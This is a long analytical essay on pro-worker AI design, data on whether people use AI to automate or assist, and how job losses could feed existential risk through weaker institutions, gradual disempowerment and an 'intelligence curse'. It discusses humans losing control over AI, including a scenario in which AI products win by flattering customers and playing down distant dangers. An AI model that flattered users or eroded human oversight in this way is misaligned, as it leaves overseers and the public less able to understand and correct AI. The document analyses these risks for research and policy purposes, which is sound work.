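In the most detailed recent proposal, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is well paid only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

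They sort technologies into five types, and consider only the last to be clearly pro-worker:

- Labour-augmenting: an electric cable stripper lets an electrician work faster. The effect on pay is ambiguous, because prices may fall as output rises.
- Capital-augmenting: a lighter, faster cable stripper improves an existing machine, with the same ambiguity.
- Automating: a robot installs the cable, and the electrician's expertise loses value.
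- Expertise-levelling: a fingertip sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which used to take a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse. Technicians gain, but the people who did this work before may lose.
- Task-creating: fibre-optic networks and automatic lighting require skills that electricians never needed before.

Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show how these types differ. One uses cameras and sensors to direct an untrained person through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and provides realistic practice cases. A third helps mechanics retrain to work on spacecraft. People work with all three tools, but the first makes the mechanic's expertise worthless, while the other two make it more useful. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the second may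 also expose experienced mechanics to competition from novices.

More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work doesn't always go to the people who lost their old jobs. After 1980, automation mainly eliminated factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more education.

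There is little evidence on real pro-worker AI. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Schneider Electric assistant that drafts maintenance reports for engineers and helps electricians find faults. It reportedly halved the average time engineers spend on a report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to increase demand for these workers, but they have no data on wages. Since each report needs half the labour, the number of jobs depends on how much more maintenance customers want.

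They propose nine policy directions to counter the commercial incentive to automate. These include directing AI investment in health care and education, taxing labour and equipment more evenly, giving workers a voice in how firms adopt AI, and protecting workers' expertise from unauthorised copying.

Joshua Gans, another economist, replied that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and doubted that anyone could tell from the paper. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effects on jobs, so a policy plan cannot reliably steer them. Gans's criticism of the definition seems too harsh for the extreme cases, since the tool for untrained people and the tool for spacecraft mechanics clearly differ, but it is stronger for everything in between. The spacecraft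 tool counts as clearly pro-worker largely because hardly anybody does the job yet, and few AI products will be for jobs like that.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, wants to test whether the company can direct its technology towards complementing workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026).

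### How far people use AI to automate or assist

Anthropic's Economic Index has the most detailed data on this question. It classifies samples of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude as automation or augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task and then gives little further input or mainly asks for changes. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or tries to learn.

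On Claude.ai, the chat service, the balance between augmentation and automation has moved back and forth. In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation made up 56% of conversations in January 2025 and automation 41%. Automation had moved ahead by August 2025, but augmentation led again in November, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to collaborate more, but still thought the underlying trend was towards automation. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again by February.

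Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software delegate much more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of this use was automation. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, even though coding was moving from the chat service to these more automated systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small requests, so a change in how Anthropic counts work may explain part of the fall.

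The latest edition, from June, shows why a count of conversations can mislead. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

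This suggests that product design affects how much people delegate, but people who already want to hand over a task may choose the product that makes this easy. Experience doesn't seem to push everyone towards automation. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months worked through tasks with it more often than newer users and delegated less, though this may reflect who keeps using the product.

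All these figures come from one company's customers, and a quick question and an afternoon's work each count as one conversation. The figures also describe how people use AI rather than what happens to their jobs, so a programmer who works closely with Claude counts as augmented even if her employer now needs half as many programmers.

### The safety case

People worried about losing control of AI have reason to favor complementary design, because it could preserve workers' skills, their oversight of AI and their bargaining power. A mechanic who still diagnoses faults can notice a bad recommendation and keep working if the AI fails. Someone who takes part in each decision has a chance to stop a harmful one. Workers who are hard to replace can refuse to cooperate with something they think is wrong. People who fear gradual disempowerment largely fear losing this last kind of influence.

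Keeping people in work doesn't always give them bargaining power or oversight of AI. A hypothetical AI tool that instructs untrained mechanics would keep a human in the process, but that human couldn't recognise a dangerous instruction and would be easy to replace. An electrician who wires data centres may have plenty of bargaining power but no oversight of the AI that runs there. The number of people in work is therefore a poor measure of human control. A safety researcher would care more about who understands the system and who can stop it.

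The evidence on skills is mixed. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most reported learning at the same rate as everyone else. But people are poor judges of skills they no longer practise, and Anthropic accepts that the answers do not rule out that users' skills have eroded. The effect also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Anthropic calculated in January that if workers stopped doing the tasks people already give to Claude, travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticketing, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations.

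### Firms have reasons to automate

Complementary design may benefit society but not appeal to the companies that would have to pay for it. Labour is the biggest item in almost every company's budget, and Brynjolfsson adds that managers find it easier to replace one task at a time than to reorganise a business. Many investors also prefer companies that can grow without hiring. Taxes also favour replacing workers. If two firms each make a billion dollars in profit and one of them employs a thousand people, that firm and its workers pay payroll and income taxes that the other avoids.

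Acemoglu and colleagues add a cultural reason: many AI researchers see building machines that exceed all human abilities as their field's highest goal. Safety creates another problem, because a company that keeps skilled people to check its AI bears the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit if they prevent a disaster.

Profit sometimes favours redesigning jobs, however. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), staff at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. This fits Brynjolfsson's point about Amazon. But the companies described reduced hiring, though few layoffs, so the reorganised workplace may need fewer people. As Anthropic's customers, they are also probably more enthusiastic about AI than most firms.

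The objection is a strong one to relying on companies' goodwill, but a weaker one to changing their incentives. Equal taxes on labour and equipment would remove one reason to automate. But firms could hire the extra workers to pack boxes rather than supervise AI, so policies meant to preserve oversight would have to require or reward it directly.

### People may become the bottleneck

As AI does more of the work, the remaining human steps slow everything down. Anthropic is an early example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention now limits how much the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

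Workers benefit at first from being a bottleneck. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the tasks that people still do take a larger share of spending when AI makes the other tasks cheaper. But being a bottleneck also makes it more profitable to find a way to do without the worker. If one reviewer delays six AI agents, removing the review could be worth far more than the reviewer's salary.

Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see and by monitoring whole chains of agents. This may be better oversight than reading every line, since a tired reader misses things, but it also makes people depend more on software to show them where to look. The company has also been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, which could leave fewer people with the experience to supervise AI later. Its hiring managers say they increasingly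 want judgement, which people usually acquire by doing junior work.

Complementary design can keep companies from removing human reviewers only if it makes them better at catching errors that matter, so that removing the reviewers would cost more than it saves. It can't do this if reviewers only add delay. A company may still remove them if the errors they catch mostly harm outsiders.

### Complementarity may not last

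Acemoglu and colleagues give a good reason to think AI will remain more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement. A machine that works alone has to be nearly flawless, while a stethoscope or a laser level only has to improve on what an expert could do without it. But this argument assumes that AI is unreliable, so it weakens as AI becomes more reliable and depends less on the expert.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher because a richer economy still needs builders, carers and electricians. AI still complements some workers in this scenario, but they are no longer the office workers who are best placed to oversee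 it.

Even that depends on leaving out robots, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek suggests that AI and robots will eventually be able to do any cognitive or physical task "if we let them". He says several of the remaining reasons to employ people are temporary, including unwritten know-how, trust in humans and legal requirements. Of these, a society could most easily choose to keep the legal requirements. A rule that a human must approve certain decisions can remain in place after the human is no longer economically necessary, although the approval may then become a formality.

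Klinova and Korinek had already allowed for this possibility in 2021. They thought steering AI towards complementing workers was among the best ways to share its gains in the short and medium run, because paid work is most people's main source of income. If AI made all labour redundant, its developers would have to share the gains in ways that did not depend on wages. That might prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the goodwill of those in control, which was Brynjolfsson's worry.

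Designing AI to complement workers seems most useful for keeping people capable and influential during a transition, and its value depends on how long the transition lasts. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If most jobs change over decades, better-designed tools could preserve much expertise. If Christiano is right that loss of control could come within three years, new tax rules and retraining schemes would probably arrive too late, and the urgent task would be to keep skilled people overseeing the few companies that build the most capable systems.

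## How economic harm could add to existential risk

Keeping people in skilled work reduces existential risk only if losing that work would increase it. The researchers who connect the two describe indirect routes, because they don't think unemployment alone could end humanity. Job losses could weaken the institutions that have to deal with pandemics and wars. They could combine with other damage from AI until society collapses. Or they could leave most people with nothing that firms and governments need, so that people gradually lose control of both. Each route involves several steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

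### Weaker institutions in a crisis

A war between great powers is a common example of an existential risk factor. The war itself might leave most of humanity alive, but it could push the countries fighting it to develop or use weapons that would not. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied this idea to the AI of their time. They wanted to connect research on present harms with research on extinction, so they looked for routes to catastrophe that don't require AI as capable as a person:

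- Information: recommendation systems spread false and divisive posts. Polarised legislatures then struggle to pass laws on serious dangers, and a misled public may refuse vaccines in a pandemic.
- Rivalry between states: a race to build AI diverts money from other dangers, tempts developers to skip safety work, and makes nuclear or biological war more likely.
- Corporate power: technology companies become rich enough to obstruct the governments that try to regulate them.
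- Surveillance: cheap monitoring lets a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would permanently ruin humanity's prospects even if nobody died.

Some evidence supports the early links. False claims about vaccines spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would make platforms pay for news. The later links are mostly inference. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not measure how much polarisation slows a government's response to a pandemic, or how much a slower response adds to the chance of extinction.

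The map doesn't include unemployment. Applying this route to job losses requires another link, for example that unemployed people stop trusting public health advice, or that a government paying for benefits has less to spend on preparing for pandemics. Both are plausible, but research on social media can't establish either.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also roughly compared the routes. Tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they consider. They were less worried about AI's effect on the relationship between states and citizens, because it leads to only one of the six, permanent repression. They call such comparisons "speculative at best", since counting the arrows on a diagram doesn't measure how strong each effect is. Later writers on gradual disempowerment treat the relationship between states and citizens as central.

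A small calculation shows how a risk factor works. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe crisis in some period, and a 10% chance that institutions would fail to contain it. The chance of an uncontained crisis is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. If economic upheaval raises the chance of failure to 15%, the total becomes 0.3%. The upheaval has not caused any crisis, but the danger is half as large again. These numbers are invented, and other assumptions give quite different results:

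| Situation | Chance of a severe crisis | Chance that institutions fail | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upheaval | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Upheaval weakens institutions | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Upheaval also makes crises more likely | 3% | 15% | 0.45% |
| Upheaval weakens institutions, but AI helps to prevent crises | 1% | 15% | 0.15% |

In the last row, the danger is lower than at the start, even though institutions are weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could help people deal with existential risks, but they deliberately leave out the benefits, so their map cannot show whether AI increases total risk.

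The calculation also gives the chance of an uncontained crisis, not of extinction. If only one in ten such crises left humanity unable to recover, the upheaval would raise the risk of that outcome from 0.02% to 0.03%. If the upheaval itself had only a one-in-four chance of happening, the average increase would be a quarter of that. A risk factor can therefore add very little, or a great deal if the crisis is likely and institutions are already close to failing.

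### One decisive event or accumulated damage

On most of the routes that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, something other than the original harm does the killing, such as a virus or a nuclear war. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks whether ordinary AI harms could add up to a catastrophe themselves. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two hypotheses:

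- Decisive risk: an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard illustration, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them.
- Accumulative risk: smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

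She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a proper basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer know which information to trust, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

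Job loss is one of several problems in this story, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much it contributes. The power cuts and the distrust might have led to the same outcome without it. She argues that the problems amplify one another, so someone who studied each alone would underestimate the danger.

A simple model of amplification assumes that each disruption sets off *k* further disruptions on average. If *k* is below 1, a single disruption leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), disruptions in total, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. Now suppose that mass unemployment raises *k* by 0.1, because families have no savings and governments have less money for emergencies. If *k* was 0.5, the total rises from 2 to 2.5. If *k* was 0.85, it rises from about 7 to 20. Job losses that are manageable in one society could therefore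 be disastrous in another where disruptions already spread more easily.

It also makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because nobody knows how close any society is to the threshold. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her account is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor how harms combine and look for early warning signs. This is a sensible research programme, but it doesn't show that a threshold is near, and she doesn't say where the thresholds are.

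Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local problem that quickly became global. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be irreparable, since most economies and supply chains recovered. An existential catastrophe requires irreparable damage, and her scenario relies on many systems failing together to cause it.

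In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the people in such scenarios move towards disaster without resisting. He thinks that Kasirzadeh and others include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out corrective feedback, such as protest, political movements and changes in public attitudes. In the simple model, these responses would lower *k*. The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, but nobody in her 2040 scenario organises successfully against any of the trends that lead to the collapse.

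### Losing control without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen through small improvements in AI, without an abrupt takeover. People might not notice this as they would a collapse.

Their argument begins with how people keep large institutions working for them. Some of this control is deliberate, as when people vote or choose what to buy. Some of it exists only because institutions need people. A company has to keep its staff willing to work, and a government has to keep its taxpayers productive, even if nobody in charge cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. They apply this to three areas:

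- The economy: people lose their wages and their part in business decisions.
- Culture: AI produces more of what people read and watch. A society whose beliefs stopped people from working used to be unable to support itself. If AI does the work, such beliefs can spread without that check.
- The state: officials rely on AI to recommend, write and carry out laws, until the government can run efficiently with hardly any participation by citizens.

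A loss in one area can cause losses in the others. For example, people without an income have less influence over politics, and a government that doesn't depend on them has less reason to protect their incomes.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers, and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. But an economy that can do without workers would presumably be very rich. People would starve only if those who controlled the wealth chose not to share it, so the important step in this pathway is the political decision about how to distribute wealth.

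### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) try to explain why states and companies might not share the wealth AI produces. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. AI that replaces workers would remove much of the first reason and could weaken the second.

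They give the example of teachers, whose jobs could disappear even though most parents would probably still want a human to teach their children. Governments pay for schools partly because educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, a government would gain little by educating anyone, and parents might not have the money to pay for a teacher themselves.

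The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Rulers who can sell oil don't need a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it won't run out and could eventually replace the soldiers and officials that even an oil state needs.

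The historical evidence is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor autocracies around 1970, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman's ruler spent heavily on public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

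Norway is an even more important exception. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. They argue from this that good institutions can break the curse, and warn that few countries have them. But the finding also weakens their prediction for many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI, because those countries already have elections and independent courts. Their best answer is that Norway still needed its citizens after it discovered oil, since most of them had jobs, paid taxes and could go on strike.

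Putting the two accounts together gives a chain of five links:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI takes over much of the work that people are paid for | Early signs, mainly among young people in a few occupations |
| Firms and governments depend less on people's labour and taxes | A lower workers' share of US income, with disputed causes |
| Institutions that depend less on people treat them worse | Many oil and mineral states, with exceptions such as Norway and Oman |
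| People can't use votes, property or protest to recover their influence | Arguments on both sides, and little direct evidence |
| The loss becomes permanent | No precedent on a global scale |

The resource curse also supports a more limited conclusion than human extinction. Ordinary people in Equatorial Guinea lost out, but the president did not. Drago and Laine describe outcomes ranging from a richer, more unequal Norway with almost no social mobility to a permanent aristocracy and, in the worst case, extinction. A permanent aristocracy might count as an existential catastrophe, since it could ruin most people's prospects forever, but some humans would still be in control.

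### Influence without a job

People who lose their wages might keep their influence in other ways. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on the online forum LessWrong, argues that humans would still own the data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they did earn wages, people could tax them at more than 50%.

This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it doesn't much help someone with no savings. The critic accepts this, and expects wealth to become extremely concentrated. Small investors might not be secure either, because someone with shares in today's largest companies could fall behind if most growth went to new firms that never sold shares to the public.

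Taxes and a basic income could help people who own nothing, but Drago and Laine doubt that governments would provide enough. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily could fall behind a rival that let its own reinvest the money. Few governments would pay a basic income to foreigners, so people in countries without AI companies might get nothing. Drago and Laine also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and hardly ever from political choice.

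That history is less discouraging than it sounds, because a government can keep people out of poverty without making them equal, and in a much richer economy a small share of the total could pay for a comfortable life. The worry about power, which Brynjolfsson shares, is harder to answer. Drago and Laine think people should be wary of any arrangement that leaves them without power, even a comfortable one.

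Voting may provide some of that power. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments still protect their pensions, in large part because they vote. Enslaved workers in the American South, by contrast, produced the country's most valuable export but had no political rights. Being economically useful is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for political influence. Pensioners are a limited example, though, because their governments still depend on millions of younger workers, and no democracy has ever operated with almost its whole population in the pensioners' position.

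If voting failed, people could threaten to revolt, as they apparently did with some success in Oman. Drago and Laine think AI would make this much harder, because a government could use it to detect opponents early and could replace soldiers with drones that would carry out any order. They cite research on how weapons have shaped societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron let rulers arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. An army of machines would be more like bronze, because whoever could afford it would no longer need many people's consent.

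### Aligned AI as a defender of human interests

AI itself might protect people from losing control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the LessWrong critic asks how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the largest AI companies could all lose their power. If researchers had solved alignment, these people would have truthful AI advisers, far more intelligent than any human, to warn them. Only a few dozen leaders would need to agree, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

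Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* responds to a related proposal that everyone should have a personal AI representative. It starts with an imaginary world in which individuals have 60% of the power to get things done, and companies and states have 20% each. Kulveit argues that if everyone gets a loyal AI, companies and states will get them too, and can pay for much better ones.

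Someone who sues a large corporation today probably faces better lawyers than their own, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. A cheap personal AI might have no chance against the best model a corporation can buy. The corporation's AI systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while those of private citizens would pursue millions of different ones. The reply concludes that personal AI would help a little, but that people would also need something like a state designed to protect their influence.

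The two positions address different questions. The reply explains how ordinary people could lose to corporations, while the critic asks how the people who run the corporations could lose. A reader who commented on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* similarly asked why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. This question remains the weakest point in the argument that everyone would lose control. There is also very little evidence about how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other. Kulveit's research group tried to study this experimentally but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

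In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the critic does describe one way even the owners might lose, and admits to finding it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt and sell it. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so those products win. People who worry about this trend use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Everyone else adopts beliefs that justify handing over more control. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover, and even if a truthful AI is available, because few people want one.

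The AI products in this scenario are aligned in the weaker sense of doing what their developer wants and approves, but not in the stronger sense of serving people's long-term interests. Some of the disagreement is about which sense of "aligned" is meant, because stronger alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment almost by definition, while weaker alignment might not.

### Whether people could reverse the damage

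A slow problem gives people time to respond. The LessWrong critic thinks this is a reason to leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. A sudden AI takeover or a coup would not give people that time, so work on those risks is more urgent.

Based on history, Jedlička also expects people to respond. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued that a new military technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Societies have often resisted, redirected or regulated new technologies, and Jedlička thinks AI's development could likewise branch or reverse. He does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

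Both arguments assume that people will still have the means to respond when they decide to. A general strike can stop a government only if that government depends on workers. Drago and Laine add that a regime which makes concessions under threat can withdraw them once the threat has gone. A slow decline is therefore easier to reverse than a sudden takeover only if people act while they still have bargaining power. This is an argument for early protection of elections, courts and the right to organise, even if the details of policy can wait.

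Resistance could also do harm. Jedlička compares the expectation of advanced AI to a rumour that a bank is about to fail. If enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, the bank fails even if it was sound. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect AI to cross some threshold, whether or not it ever does. Fear of mass unemployment could cause serious political conflict while most people still have jobs. Such fear might weaken institutions and act as an existential risk factor, even if the predicted job losses never came.

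### Jobs and wages in late 2026

Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse both require AI to take over a large share of paid work. By late 2026, this had not happened in any country with good data. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

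The clearest signs of change are among people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. This pattern is consistent with firms using AI to avoid hiring beginners while keeping existing staff.

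Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must have caused at least part of the decline. The American and French studies reduce the influence of such factors by comparing groups, but they can't remove it completely, because jobs exposed to AI may also be more sensitive to interest rates or to the fortunes of technology companies.

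Direct layoffs are a small part of AI's effect on jobs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. Companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which would make the count too high. But the count could also be too low because it leaves out people whom firms never hired, and the French data suggest that the effect is on hiring.

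Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than total AI layoffs. But these jobs do little for the people who lose work to AI. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and few graphic designers can quickly become electricians. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the data centres are finished.

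The distribution of income may matter more to the intelligence curse than the number of jobs, because a firm can keep its workers and still depend on them less. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, 2026), putting the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The economy was growing quickly, at an annual rate of 4.3% (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), so workers were getting a smaller share of a larger total.

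This is what the theory predicts, but other explanations are possible. Gross domestic income includes profits, rents, some taxes and an allowance for equipment wearing out. Workers' share can therefore fall without AI replacing anyone, because companies gain market power or own more computers, which lose value quickly. Crossing 50% has no special economic meaning. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share falls by about 15 percentage points by 2030. Korinek and colleagues start from 60%, so they must be using a broader measure of labour income than the official one, and the two levels are not comparable. But a fall of that size would be hard to explain without AI.

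None of these figures measures political control. A 22-year-old who can't find a job as a programmer still has a vote, and a government may respond to high youth unemployment by paying more attention to young people. Low unemployment would not prove that people were in control either, since officials could come to rely on AI they don't understand even while everyone has a job. The figures also cover the effects of AI only up to 2026, so they can't show what would happen if AI could do most jobs, which is the condition Drago and Laine's argument depends on.

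Researchers would have to look elsewhere for evidence about control, at whether laws still follow what voters want, whether strikes still win concessions, and whether officials can overrule the AI systems they use. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, they would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could work. This sign could still mislead, because Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies.

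## The case for setting separate priorities

If one agenda covers both job losses and extinction, people who put human survival first might fear that the money will go to easier problems, while people who put today's victims first might fear that those victims will become a side issue. Both groups could want separate priorities even if they disagree about which problem should get more resources.

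### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The usual argument for concentrating on existential risk relies on a method for comparing social problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, divides the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

- Scale: how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
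- Solvability, or tractability: what fraction of the problem people would solve if they doubled the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness: the less people already spend on it, the larger the percentage increase from one more dollar.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, so a very large difference in one can decide the result. By this method, a dollar spent on reducing factory farming has a big advantage over a dollar spent on global health, because people already spend about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on reducing factory farming.

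Existential risk scores highly on scale, especially for 80,000 Hours, which judges scale mainly by the effect on future generations. Mass unemployment could ruin hundreds of millions of lives, but later generations could recover from it, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing.

Existential risk also seems more neglected. Todd observes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that most people who want to do good focus on the problems they see around them, which in rich countries often include unemployment. Far fewer people work on catastrophic risks from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* estimated the number at about 300 in 2022 and now puts it at a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

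Solvability is the weakest part of the argument. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted safety research to get more priority, but most also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Some people think nobody can make much progress on alignment without stopping AI development altogether. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, but nobody has measured how much of the risk doubling the effort would remove.

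The result also depends on how people define the problems. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, well-chosen problem will usually look better than a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks better than "global health". Comparing alignment with labour policy is unfair for this reason, because labour policy covers areas as different as minimum wages and job centres. It might be fairer to compare alignment with research on how to keep skilled people in charge of AI at work. Very few people do this research, so it could be more neglected than alignment, though it would also solve a smaller problem.

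### A worked example with logarithmic returns

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the benefits of research in a field tend to grow with the logarithm of the money spent. In one of his examples, US spending on drug research has grown exponentially, but the number of new drugs approved has grown only linearly.

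Suppose that one field has $1 billion and another has $100 million:

1. The value of spending *x* dollars in a field is *a* ln(*x*), where *a* is a weight for how much the problem matters and how solvable it is.
2. Every doubling of the budget adds the same value, about 0.69*a*, whether the field starts with $1 million or $1 billion.
3. The next dollar is worth the slope of this curve, which is *a*/*x*.
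4. The next dollar is worth the same in both fields only if the $1 billion field has ten times the weight of the $100 million field.

If the two problems matter equally, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller field. A funder who prefers the larger field has to believe that its problem matters more than ten times as much.

The factor of ten depends on the logarithm. Cotton-Barratt expected his rule to break down in very new and very mature fields, and cited research that found a square-root relationship in new ones. AI safety is still a young field, so its returns might follow a square root instead:

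| Value of spending *x* dollars | Value of the next dollar | Weight the $1 billion field needs, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| *a* ln(*x*) | *a*/*x* | 10 times |
| *a*√*x* | *a*/(2√*x*) | About 3.2 times |
| *ax* | *a* | The same |

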